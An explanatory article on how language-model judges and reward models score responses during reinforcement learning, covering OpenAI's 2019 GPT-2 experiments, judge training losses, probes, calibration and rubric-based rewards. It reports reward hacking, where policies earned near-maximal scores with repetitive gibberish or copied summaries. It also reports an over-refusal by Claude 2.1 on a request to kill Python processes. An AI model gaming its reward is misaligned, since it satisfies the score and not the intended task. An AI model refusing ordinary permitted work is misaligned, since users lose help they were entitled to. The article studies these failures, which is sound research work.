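# Small language models as judges of stated values in reward training

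## What is a values coach, and what does it do in training?

A values coach is a language model that scores another language model's responses during training by how well they fit a set of written values. An algorithm then uses the scores to adjust the model being trained so that it produces more high-scoring responses. The name comes from *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (2024), the script of an animated video by Jai and Writer (a pen name) for the YouTube channel Rational Animations. Researchers call the same component a judge, or a reward model if it outputs a single number for each response.

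### From predicting text to earning a reward

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, mostly web pages. After this stage, the model does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a stray line about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

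Part of that change comes from imitation, in which developers collect good answers and train the model to predict them token by token. Reinforcement learning instead works on whole responses and gives the model no example answer to copy. The model writes a response and receives a number for it, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward ones less likely. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, and an action is a complete response to a prompt.

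Lambert uses a thermostat as an example of a reward that is easy to define. The thermostat gets one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and zero otherwise. Nobody can write such a rule for whether a sentence is cheerful or a summary is good, so the obvious approach is to ask people to judge.

People are too slow and too expensive to judge every response in training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the OpenAI paper behind the script, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million responses. They had 5,000 human labels for the simpler tasks, or one for every 400 responses, and 60,000 for the harder ones, or one for every 33. According to OpenAI's summary, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), a label took about half an hour to come back from the contractor. The simpler tasks used batches of 1,024 responses,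 so a run that waited half an hour for people at every batch would have lasted about 41 days. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of a judgement from a leading AI model at under a cent.

People label a small sample of responses, and a second model, the judge, learns to predict their labels. The judge then scores the millions of responses that no person will read.

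### The script's cast

Writer presents this arrangement as a story with characters. The Apprentice starts as an exact copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and writes continuations of prompts. Human evaluators rate the continuations using OpenAI's guidelines. The Values Coach learns to predict these ratings, and the Apprentice trains on its feedback. But the Values Coach is "kind of gullible" and gives high ratings to text full of the right words, even if they don't form a sentence. Training therefore also uses a Coherence Coach, an unaltered GPT-2 that judges only whether the text is realistic. Together, the two coaches form the Megacoach.

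| In the script | Technical name | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | Policy | The language model in training, which produces the responses |
| Values Coach | Judge (here a reward model) | A second model that outputs one score per response, after training on human labels |
| Coherence Coach | Reference model, with the KL penalty | A frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and a deduction that grows as the policy moves away from it |
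| Megacoach | Combined reward | The judge's score minus the KL penalty |

A values coach can give nonsense a high score. The script's example ("yes happily please kind thank for doggo apple helping pie") is invented, but Ziegler and colleagues report real ones. They trained a policy to score highly on an automatic sentiment classifier, with no Coherence Coach to keep the text coherent, and got continuations such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this policy's output 99.97% likely to be positive.

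The Coherence Coach is the character that fits its technical counterpart least well. A reference model gives no verdict on whether a response is coherent. The training code takes the response that the policy has just written, looks up how probable it was under the policy and how probable under the reference model, and subtracts one logarithm from the other. The average of that difference over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

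$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \rho(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and ρ the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows when the policy gives more probability to text that is improbable under the reference model. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats on one task and 6 on another. A divergence of 10 nats spread over a 24-token continuation means that a typical token was about one and a half times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference model.

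The KL penalty measures how far the model being trained has moved from its starting point. It encourages coherent text only because the starting model wrote coherently, so it also penalizes a sensible response in an unusual style. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the judge's score usually comes once, at the end of a response, while the penalty is spread across its tokens.

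### What OpenAI trained in 2019

The script makes these experiments sound grander than the paper supports. It opens with a GPT-2 that would plan crimes and promote hatred, and a company that wanted a model with some kind of human values. According to the video's description, preserved in Lifeboat Foundation's *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (2024), researchers were trying to make GPT-2 "as helpful and ethical as possible".

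The four tasks in Ziegler and colleagues were much narrower. In two of them, the policy continued a short excerpt from a novel, and raters chose either the most "positive and happy" continuation or the most "vividly descriptive" one. In the other two, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. The guidelines for each task were a few lines long. The closest they came to ethics was an instruction in the happiness task to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative. That instruction matters to the script's plot, in which a coding error reverses the reward. The researchers were partly motivated by safety, and they hoped that reward learning would one day teach models criteria such as "don't lie". But nobody in 2019 trained GPT-2 on a general code of conduct, and the results are evidence only about cheerfulness, description and summarising.

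The values coach, or judge, was about as large as the policy it helped train. Both started from the same version of GPT-2, with 774 million parameters and 36 layers. The researchers reasoned that a judge has to understand language to score it, so they took the language model they had, gave it a new final layer that outputs a score, and trained it as a separate network. The reference model was a third copy. For the two continuation tasks, the researchers first trained the shared starting model further on a collection of books, so it differed slightly from the GPT-2 in the script.

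The classifier that passed the gibberish, in one of the paper's side experiments, was a small scorer with six layers, trained on Amazon reviews. When raters compared a policy trained on this classifier with one trained on human labels, they preferred the human-label policy in 77% of cases. This result is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the classifier had also learned a different notion of "positive" from product reviews than the one the raters applied to fiction. Judges smaller than their policies came in later work.

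### The chain of approximations

Writer explains that the Apprentice learns to satisfy the Values Coach. This approximates satisfying the human evaluators, which approximates satisfying OpenAI's guidelines, which in turn approximates satisfying OpenAI's actual values. Something can be lost at each step, and the 2019 experiments include examples for nearly every one.

A policy can fall short of what the judge rewards simply because training stopped early. In a test where they could estimate the best attainable score, Ziegler and colleagues found that the policy was still significantly below it after 2 million responses, and that longer training largely closed the gap. This kind of shortfall is fairly harmless. The gibberish is worse because the policy earned almost the highest possible score for useless text.

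The judge learns from a limited sample of labels but has to score responses unlike any in the sample, because the policy keeps changing. The labels are also noisy. When asked to pick the happiest of four continuations, two raters agreed 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For Reddit summaries, they agreed 46% of the time. Even the researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of questions. With no single rater to imitate, the judge can at best learn the tendencies the raters share.

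Raters may share a preference because they take the same shortcut instead of following their guidelines. The guidelines for summaries asked for something useful that stated the important points accurately. Raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. But the policy mostly copied, taking 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles whole from the source. Raters even preferred the first three sentences of an article to a human summary of it, while the researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. OpenAI suggests that raters wanted to work quickly, and that checking whether a summary copies is quick. The agreement rates loosely fit this explanation. On Reddit summaries, raters agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% (±5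 points) of the time.

The raters were only partly responsible for the copying, because the researchers had not written down everything they wanted. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but never mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. Similarly, the happiness guidelines asked for the most positive continuation without saying that it should make sense or stay on topic. Ziegler and colleagues knew this and relied on the KL penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, so part of what they valued was in the reference model rather than in the guidelines or the judge.

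Longer documents can still fail to capture the values they are meant to describe. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out at length the values that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, but they expect the text to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory in certain cases". If one of the company's narrower guidelines ever seems to require something unethical, they think the most likely explanation is bad wording or a situation that nobody foresaw. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself uses the document to rank possible responses, and these rankings can then serve as training data for later models. Where that happens, a model interprets the guidelines in place of a human rater, but it remains uncertain whether the guidelines capture the intended values.

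A training run measures only the first of these steps. A rising score from the judge shows that the policy is getting better at satisfying the judge. Checking the later steps requires evidence from outside the run, which human evaluation does not automatically provide. Raters preferred the 2019 policies to plain GPT-2 in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description, but they came from the same pool of people whose labels had trained the judge. This kind of evaluation, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous", can confirm that the judge and the policy have fitted the raters, but not that the raters were measuring what the researchers cared about.

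### Judges and filters

A judge is easy to confuse with a safety filter, since both are models that read a response and decide whether it is acceptable. A judge is used only during training, where its scores change the policy's parameters. Safety filters are used after release and do not change the model. Lambert mentions Llama Guard and WildGuard, which chat products can use to intercept prompts and responses.

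A filter that misreads a message wrongly blocks it or lets it through. If a judge consistently overrates some kind of response during training, the policy learns to produce more of it, which affects every user of the released model. It can be hard to tell from a model's behavior alone which kind of mistake occurred. In 2023 Claude 2.1 declined to tell a user how to kill the Python processes on a server, apparently because of the word "kill". Lambert attributes such refusals partly to the settings around the released model, such as the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation, although this one looks like excessive caution learned in training.

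## How is the judge built and trained?

Ziegler and colleagues trained their 2019 judge only on raters' picks of the best of four responses. The judge never received the written guidelines, so they could influence it only through those picks. Researchers have trained many later judges the same way, although they now often take the labels from a larger model instead of people, and some train only a tiny part of the judge.

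### From four responses to one score

For each prompt, the researchers sampled four responses from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, and a rater picked the best. Showing four at once saves work because the rater reads the prompt only once. The raters had the guidelines but also learned from 50 to 100 example comparisons that the researchers had labelled. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions therefore "do not completely define the task".

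At each position in a text, this version of GPT-2 computes 1,280 numbers that represent the text so far. Its original last layer converts them into a probability for each of 50,257 possible next tokens. The judge's new last layer instead multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. The new weights start random, so the first scores are meaningless, but the rest of the network keeps the weights it learned from predicting text.

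Training then adjusts the whole network so that the picked response scores higher than the other three. A formula called the softmax converts the four scores into four probabilities that add up to one, and the loss measures how little probability the judge gave to the rater's actual pick:

$$\mathrm{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y₀ to y₃ are the four responses, b is the number of the response the rater picked, and r is the judge's score. The equation printed in the 2019 paper lacks the minus sign. Minimising it would push the probability of the picked response towards zero, but the trained judges did learn to favour what raters liked, so the missing sign is presumably a misprint. It is separate from the coding error in the script's plot.

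Suppose the judge gives the four responses scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the rater picks the first. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48. The judge therefore gives the first response a probability of 7.39/11.48, or 0.64, and the loss is −log 0.64, or 0.44. If the rater had picked the last response, which has a probability of 0.03, the loss would have been 3.44. A judge that scored all four equally would have a loss of 1.39 whichever response the rater picked.

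The loss also determines how strongly training pushes each score up or down. In the example, it pushes the picked response's score up with a strength of 0.36, the difference between its probability of 0.64 and 1. It pushes the other scores down with strengths of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the second most probable response gets most of the downward push. The researchers trained on each label only once to keep the judge from memorising such a small set.

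Only differences between scores affect this loss. Adding 10 to all four scores does not change it, so the judge's zero point is arbitrary and can shift whenever the researchers retrain the judge. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the starting model. After that, a score of 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations better than the starting model's average response.

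Most open-source training code still rescales the scores of newly sampled responses, according to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025). The paper shows that rescaling can go wrong when a judge scores a response piece by piece. Opening pieces are often greetings, which carry little information and get low scores. When all pieces were rescaled with the same mean and spread, training discouraged greetings and produced what the paper calls an "impolite LM".

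Rescaling also can't make scores comparable between prompts. The loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so summaries of two different posts can both score 1 even if one summary is better. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) count this among the main weaknesses of reward models trained on comparisons.

### Two responses instead of four

Most later work compares two responses at a time, using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₀ as

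$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the loss as

$$\mathrm{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. This is the four-way formula with two options. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points to 95%.

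The formula has no separate outcome for a tie. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an outsider's account of using OpenAI's released code to train a model on folk tunes, handles this by recording each tie as two comparisons, with each tune winning once. The loss for that pair is then lowest when the two scores are equal.

### Why raters compared responses instead of grading them

In an earlier version of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to score responses from 1 to 10. A score could carry more information than a comparison, but people found it hard to give fine-grained scores consistently. Two good raters might rank responses the same way while one scored everything higher, so the researchers had to convert between their scales. Many scores also clustered around values such as 7 and 8, which let a careless rater pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.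 Scores drifted during training too, as raters got used to the improving responses. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

Comparisons don't show whether any of the responses is acceptable. If all four summaries are inaccurate, the rater still has to pick one, and the judge learns only that it was better than the other three. This is a limitation for stated values, because the best of several responses can still fail a guideline such as "don't include information that isn't in the text". The 2026 judges described below mostly avoid this problem by giving a yes-or-no verdict on one requirement at a time.

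### Why the judge is a separate network

The researchers could have used one network with two output layers instead of two copies of GPT-2. This would have saved computation, and they hoped it would also keep the judge as capable as the policy, and therefore harder to exploit.

The researchers tried several times to use one shared network for the policy and the judge, but couldn't get it to work. The policy trained on 2 million responses, while the judge had at most 60,000 labels. To stay accurate as a judge, the shared network needed many passes over those labels, which made it overfit, meaning that it learned the particular examples instead of what they had in common. With two networks, the researchers could stop training the judge after one pass and continue training the policy. The judge also doesn't have to be the same size as the policy.

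### Why the judge goes stale

As training changes the policy, its responses become less like the starting model's responses, which raters first compared. Suppose raters shown short summaries usually prefer the longer one because it leaves less out. A judge that learns "longer is better" will predict their picks well. If the policy later writes summaries three times as long, the judge will still reward length, even though raters might prefer shorter ones.

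Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited labels may not produce the best judge for the current policy's responses if all of the labels are for the starting model's responses. A judge generally can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the data. The best approximation for the current policy's responses is usually different.

The direct remedy is to label new responses during training. In the 2019 runs that used this method, Ziegler and colleagues trained the judge once at the start and 19 more times during the run. Each time, they started again from the original language model, gave it a new random output layer and trained it on all the labels collected so far. They required three-quarters of the labels due during training to be collected by the halfway point of a run.

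Fresh labels made little difference on the two style tasks. Raters comparing policies trained on 5,000 fixed labels with policies trained on 5,000 fresh ones split 50–50 on happiness and 48–52 on description. Extra labels hardly mattered either. Policies trained on 20,000 fixed labels won only 52% and 53% of comparisons against those trained on 5,000. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the language model needed very little data to learn these styles.

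Fresh labels did seem to help with summaries. Raters preferred the policy with fresh labels on 71% of Reddit posts according to the paper's introduction, but on 64% according to its results table, which also lists 65% for news articles. The table's figures are safer to use because they come with a description of the test, in which three raters voted on each of 1,024 posts or articles.

Even the 64% result is weaker evidence than it looks, because two training runs can evidently differ a lot for reasons unrelated to the quality of their data. On Reddit posts, a policy trained on 60,000 fresh labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, and with 1,024 comparisons, chance in the voting would rarely move a result by more than about three points. On overlap with human-written summaries, the policy with fresh labels scored almost the same on Reddit posts and about three points higher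 on news articles, a gap that Ziegler and colleagues say may be largely noise. The best reason to believe fresh labels help is that raters favoured the policy trained on them by a similar margin on both datasets.

Collecting labels during training was also difficult. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole run, and the researchers often discovered poor raters only after the judge had learned from their labels. They concluded that working in batches would be better: train the judge, freeze it while the policy trains, collect labels for the new policy's responses, and repeat.

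The folk-tune project worked this way on a much smaller scale, with about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds between November 2019 and January 2020. Its policy kept producing repetitive strings of notes that the judge wrongly scored highly. The author marked these as losers and added them to the next round's data, eventually automating this with a list of known bad patterns. Tunes from the trained policy won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. The author suspects there were too few ratings.

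Anthropic had more success with the same idea. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the company retrained its judges and policies roughly weekly on new human feedback from deployed models, and that raters preferred the resulting models by a substantial margin.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to update the judge without any new labels. Their method goes back to the old comparisons and gives more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight for each pair is based on the ratio

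$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)\,\rho(y_l \mid x)}$$

where π is the current policy and ρ the model that wrote the responses. They retrained the judge after every 100,000 responses and also moved the reference model forward, so that the KL penalty measured distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. A reward model with 8 billion parameters took the place of human raters. By its verdict, summaries from a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the dataset's reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% under ordinary training.

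The reweighting may account for little of the improvement. In a set of single runs, ordinary training reached 59.6%. Moving the reference model forward while keeping the old judge raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came without any change to the judge. To keep extreme ratios from dominating, the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001. A pair that had become a million times more likely under the new policy therefore counted at most 1.4% more than before. Some of the remaining gain may come from replacing the first judge with one that makes different mistakes.

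Other recent methods update the judge continuously. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes one that scores a group of responses from the current policy, discards the ambiguous ones and trains the judge to separate the rest into better and worse. This needs no new labels, but the judge learns from its own verdicts, so it is hard to see how it would correct a mistake it makes consistently. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for signs that the judge is out of date, such as a shift in the spread of scores or high-scoring responses that do badly on independent checks.

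### Three ways to read a verdict from a small model

The 2019 judge has a new output layer and needs training before its scores are meaningful. A model that can already follow instructions could instead answer a question about the response. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of getting a verdict from the same small model. In each case, the model receives a prompt, a response and one criterion, a requirement that the response either meets or fails. In one example, the prompt is a question about how stars release energy, the response is a single phrase about hydrogen fusing into helium, and the criterion requires an explanation that fusion converts mass into energy.

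The simplest way to get a verdict is to let the model write its answer and have a program look for "Yes" or "No" in the text. Large developers use more elaborate versions of this. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that DeepSeek-V4 has no separate reward model, because the policy itself writes judgements guided by a list of criteria. However, writing takes time, and a small model sometimes produces text from which the program can't extract a verdict. A yes or no also doesn't show how close the decision was.

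The second way skips the writing. The model reads the same question, and the program looks up the probabilities that it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next token:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}), \qquad p = \sigma(\Delta)$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02, the margin Δ is 1.10 and the score p is 0.75. The other 92%, spread over every other token, has no effect. This method always gives a score, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

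The third way is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the verdict from the model's internal calculations rather than from its answer. As the model reads the question, each layer computes a list of numbers at every token, as GPT-2 did in the 2019 judge. Xie and colleagues take one layer's numbers at the last token, multiply each by a learned weight, add them up and convert the total into a probability. The calculation is much like that of the 2019 judge's output layer, but they train only the probe, not the language model.

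A probe can work when the other two methods fail, because a model may compute something relevant to the verdict without using it properly in its answer. In the example about stars, the small model wrote that the response met the criterion, while the probe correctly indicated that it did not. For small models without further training, probes were the most accurate of the three methods overall, although they made some mistakes that the written verdicts avoided.

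None of these scores is automatically a trustworthy probability. Among responses that a judge scores at 0.8, about 80% should really meet the requirement, a property called calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrate a judge that decides whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results, because language models tend to favour an option for its position. They then adjust the averaged probability p with two numbers, a and b:

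$$p' = \sigma\big(a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the judge used in training, they chose a and b from 1,024 labelled responses that other models had written, then froze them.

One test measured whether the judge stayed calibrated as the policy changed. Over 25,600 of the policy's own responses, the average gap between the judge's probabilities and the share of correct answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the same underlying model when its judgments were read from the probabilities it gave to the answer options. But when the policy trained only on problems it usually got wrong, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 to answers that were correct 17% of the time. This judge had about 26 billion parameters and the policy only 1.7 billion, so the result doesn't show that a small judge would stay calibrated. It is also easier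 to check whether a mathematical answer is correct than whether a response follows most stated values.

### Training small judges on labels from larger models

By 2026, the labels used to train a small judge often come from another language model. Xie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o check 500 responses to science questions against lists of criteria to train the judge they used in reinforcement learning. This produced 3,766 yes-or-no labels for about $2.43. They trained the judge's probe on 450 of the responses and used the other 50 to choose which layer it reads. They then kept the judge frozen while they trained the policy.

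A judge trained this way learns GPT-4o's reading of the criteria, including its mistakes. To check that reading, the researchers labelled 100 responses themselves without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. They agreed with it on 90.9% of decisions, with more important criteria given more weight. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity, which are closer to what many written values describe. The check also used general prompts rather than the science questions the training judge learned from, so it provides little evidence about errors specific to those questions.

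Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, train probes on even less data. They had the much larger DeepSeek-V3 mark solutions to reasoning problems from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic and fluency. The solutions came from a mid-sized model, chosen because it would produce both good and bad ones. They then kept equal numbers for each mark, typically fewer than 100. To build a probe, they tested each layer separately, ranked the layers and combined the best few, trying several classifiers and ways of summarising the tokens. Trying so many combinations on so little data makes it easier to pick one that did well by luck. This is less likely with Xie and colleagues' probe, which uses one layer and one token.

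Others still train the whole judge on comparisons, as in 2019, but without human raters. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 20,000 pairs of responses, using the two-response loss. They compared labels from GPT-4 with labels from automatic judging programs, which cost about a fiftieth as much. On a separate benchmark, the judges trained on the programs' labels scored about four points higher on average than those trained on GPT-4's.

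Judges that write out their reasoning need a different kind of training. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the dominant method. The judge compares two responses, writes its reasons and names a winner. It earns a reward of 1 if the winner matches the label and 0 otherwise. Every token the judge writes gets the same credit, so a judge that considers the wrong qualities but happens to name the right winner is rewarded for its reasoning too.

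Hong and colleagues instead use the short explanations that human annotators often write alongside their choices. They run the same model with and without the annotator's explanation, and train the version without it to match the next-token probabilities of the version with it. Passages that name or define the qualities the judge will consider make up 16.7% of the tokens but account for 44.4% of the total difference between the two versions, so the training signal is strongest there. On the more subjective kinds of question in their tests, judges trained this way were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than judges trained by reinforcement learning.

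## How do written values become scores?

Developers can turn a written value into a numerical score in several ways. They can train the judge on labels from raters who applied the value, include the value's text in the judge's input, or split the value into criteria that the judge checks separately. They can also train a judge to apply any principle it receives. The choice affects how closely the scores follow the value and how much work it takes to change the value later.

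The value "do not lecture the user when refusing" is a useful example because it is short but its boundaries are unclear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a related case in which a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response helps with the plan, while the response marked as a violation starts with ethical questions for the user to consider. This example is useful for judging responses to requests that the model should fulfil, but it doesn't settle how much explanation a refusal can include before it becomes a lecture.

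### Learning the value from labels

To teach a judge this value by example, developers would collect refusals, ask raters to mark the ones that lecture, and train a classifier on the marks. As with OpenAI's 2019 judge, the written value would affect the scores only through those marks.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, used labels in this way to discourage GPT-2 from describing behaviour that breaks social norms. They started with a classifier that two of them had helped build in 2019, based on BERT, a language model made for analysing text. Its training sentences came from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well, so the character's name served as the label.

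The policy was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The researchers first trained it on a collection of stories or plot summaries, then had it continue sentences from the same collection. The classifier gave each continuation a label C(s), which was 1 if the sentence s was normative and 0 if it wasn't. The loss for a sentence works out as

$$\mathrm{loss}(s) = \bar{\ell}(s)\,\big[1 + \rho\beta\,(1 - C(s))\big]$$

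where ℓ̄(s) is the average loss for predicting the sentence's words, ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and β shrinks it by a twentieth of its starting value with each round of training. A normative sentence keeps its ordinary loss and a non-normative one gets a larger loss. The formula alone doesn't explain why this would work. Minimising a larger prediction loss makes the target words more likely, and the paper doesn't make clear whether those are the policy's own words. The measured results are better evidence for the method.

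To check the classifiers, Peng and colleagues had crowd workers label sentences that the policy had written. The classifiers matched the majority label for 81% of sentences based on a catalogue of plots, 82% of those based on science fiction summaries and 91% of those based on everyday stories. They were about 4 to 8 points more accurate on sentences from the original collections.

According to crowd workers, training reduced the share of non-normative text in all three collections, from 58% to 23% for everyday stories, from 73% to 53% for the plot catalogue and from 27% to 18% for science fiction. These are relative reductions of 61%, 27% and 31%, although the first two are based on only 50 sentences per model. For science fiction, the relative reduction was larger by the judge classifier's count (55%) than by the crowd workers' ratings (31%).

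The largest reduction came from a second classifier, which the researchers trained on newly collected labels because the one trained on the comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* worked poorly on everyday stories. Labels for a similar quality would have been a poor substitute. When the researchers classified 600 science fiction sentences for both normativity and sentiment, the two labels matched for only 53%. A ready-made classifier for rudeness would probably also be a poor substitute for one that detects lecturing, since a lecture can be polite.

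The classifier judged each sentence without its context. A model judging whether a response lectures the user would need the user's request and the whole response, because the same moral advice might be welcome if the user had asked for it.

### Putting the rule in the judge's input

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave their judge the text of the rule it was applying. They worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web for evidence, and wrote 23 rules for it, each short enough for a rater to understand on its own. One was "Do not make statements which are threatening." Another banned financial advice but allowed answers to general questions about investment.

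Each rater received a rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then recorded whether it had. The rule model, as the researchers called this judge, learned to predict those records. It received a dialogue d and a rule k, and training made it more likely to answer "Yes" or "No" as the rater had. Its score is the estimated probability that the chatbot broke the rule anywhere in the dialogue:

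$$r(d, k) = P(\text{rule } k \text{ broken in } d)$$

For the example value, the input would be a dialogue that contains a refusal, followed by "do not lecture the user when refusing". A score of 0.7 would mean the judge considers a lecture more likely than not. One network handled all the rules, so training on one rule could help with another. The judge started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model as the chatbot, so it was not small, although the researchers trained only its last 16 layers.

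Glaese and colleagues compared this judge with a general safety classifier that was never given a rule. Both learned from the same 538 dialogues, with 30% held back for testing, and both had to detect whether a dialogue broke any rule. They were scored by AUC, the probability that a judge gives a higher score to a random dialogue with a violation than to a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5. The rule model reached 0.85 and the general classifier 0.77. With half the training data, the rule model reached 0.81 and the general classifier 0.69.

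The text of the rule may explain only part of the difference. The rule model had a separate label for every rule, while the general classifier had only one label per dialogue. The rule model also produced its output in words, which a language model can already do, whereas the general classifier needed a new output layer.

Specific rules also helped the raters agree. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was 0.53 when raters judged specific harm rules and the researchers combined the answers, and 0.37 when raters judged whether the same dialogues were harmful in general. More consistent labels would improve any judge, whether or not its input included the rule.

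But specific rules don't cover every bad response. When raters tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 dialogues contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered. Likewise, a rule against lecturing would not cover a five-word refusal that mocks the user.

### Splitting the value into criteria

A judge can also check several narrower criteria, as OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards and the small judges of Xie and colleagues do. The reward is then a weighted sum of the results:

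$$R = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Here sᵢ is the response's score on criterion i and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. For example, "Do not lecture the user when refusing" might become three criteria, with weights invented here for illustration: +1 if the refusal clearly states what the model won't do, −1 if it includes unrequested moral advice, and −2 if it criticises the user's character. A clear refusal with neither fault would score 1. Adding moral advice would lower the score to 0, and criticising the user's character as well would lower it to −2.

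In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to turn Anthropic's entire constitution into 329 criteria, then revised the list over several passes. Each criterion had to describe a single behaviour, and a higher score always had to mean more of it, so they scored overly harsh and overly soft feedback separately. Refusals likewise need separate criteria for lecturing and for giving no explanation. If one criterion measured the amount of explanation, the best score would be somewhere in the middle, and no single weight could reward that.

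Some behaviours can't be scored from one response. For example, agreement with a user may be sincere or sycophantic (meant to please). To tell them apart, the researchers removed the user's opinion from the prompt, generated new responses, and had the judge score whether the substance had changed.

The researchers estimated the weights with three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters. Guided by the constitution, each model ranked sets of responses and scored them on 89 criteria relevant to the tests. The researchers then found the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings. After that, they could change any weight by hand. A higher weight on fulfilling requests made the trained models more helpful but also more harmful. Changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments shifted the models' political lean, even on topics left out of training.

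This method gives unusually direct control over the reward. However, in these tests Gaebler and colleagues trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring response from a fixed set instead of using reinforcement learning, so the model couldn't search for responses that exploit the criteria.

A judge can check all the criteria in one pass or each one separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly uses separate checks to avoid the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the marks for unrelated qualities. In a single pass, a warm, well-written refusal that lectures the user might still get credit for not lecturing. Separate checks require more calls to the judge.

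### Supplying any principle at scoring time

Sparrow's rule model learned from labels for the rules it would later apply. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wanted a judge that could apply new principles without further training. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, using 150 for training and 50 for testing. Their 8-billion-parameter judge receives a principle, a prompt and several responses, writes out its reasoning, and then scores and ranks the responses.

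The labels came from larger language models. To build the test, the researchers had four of them score each response from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the principle. A program then searched for the longest ranking that enough of the models supported. The researchers made the training data in much the same way, with about 4,000 examples, equivalent to 173,000 comparisons between two responses.

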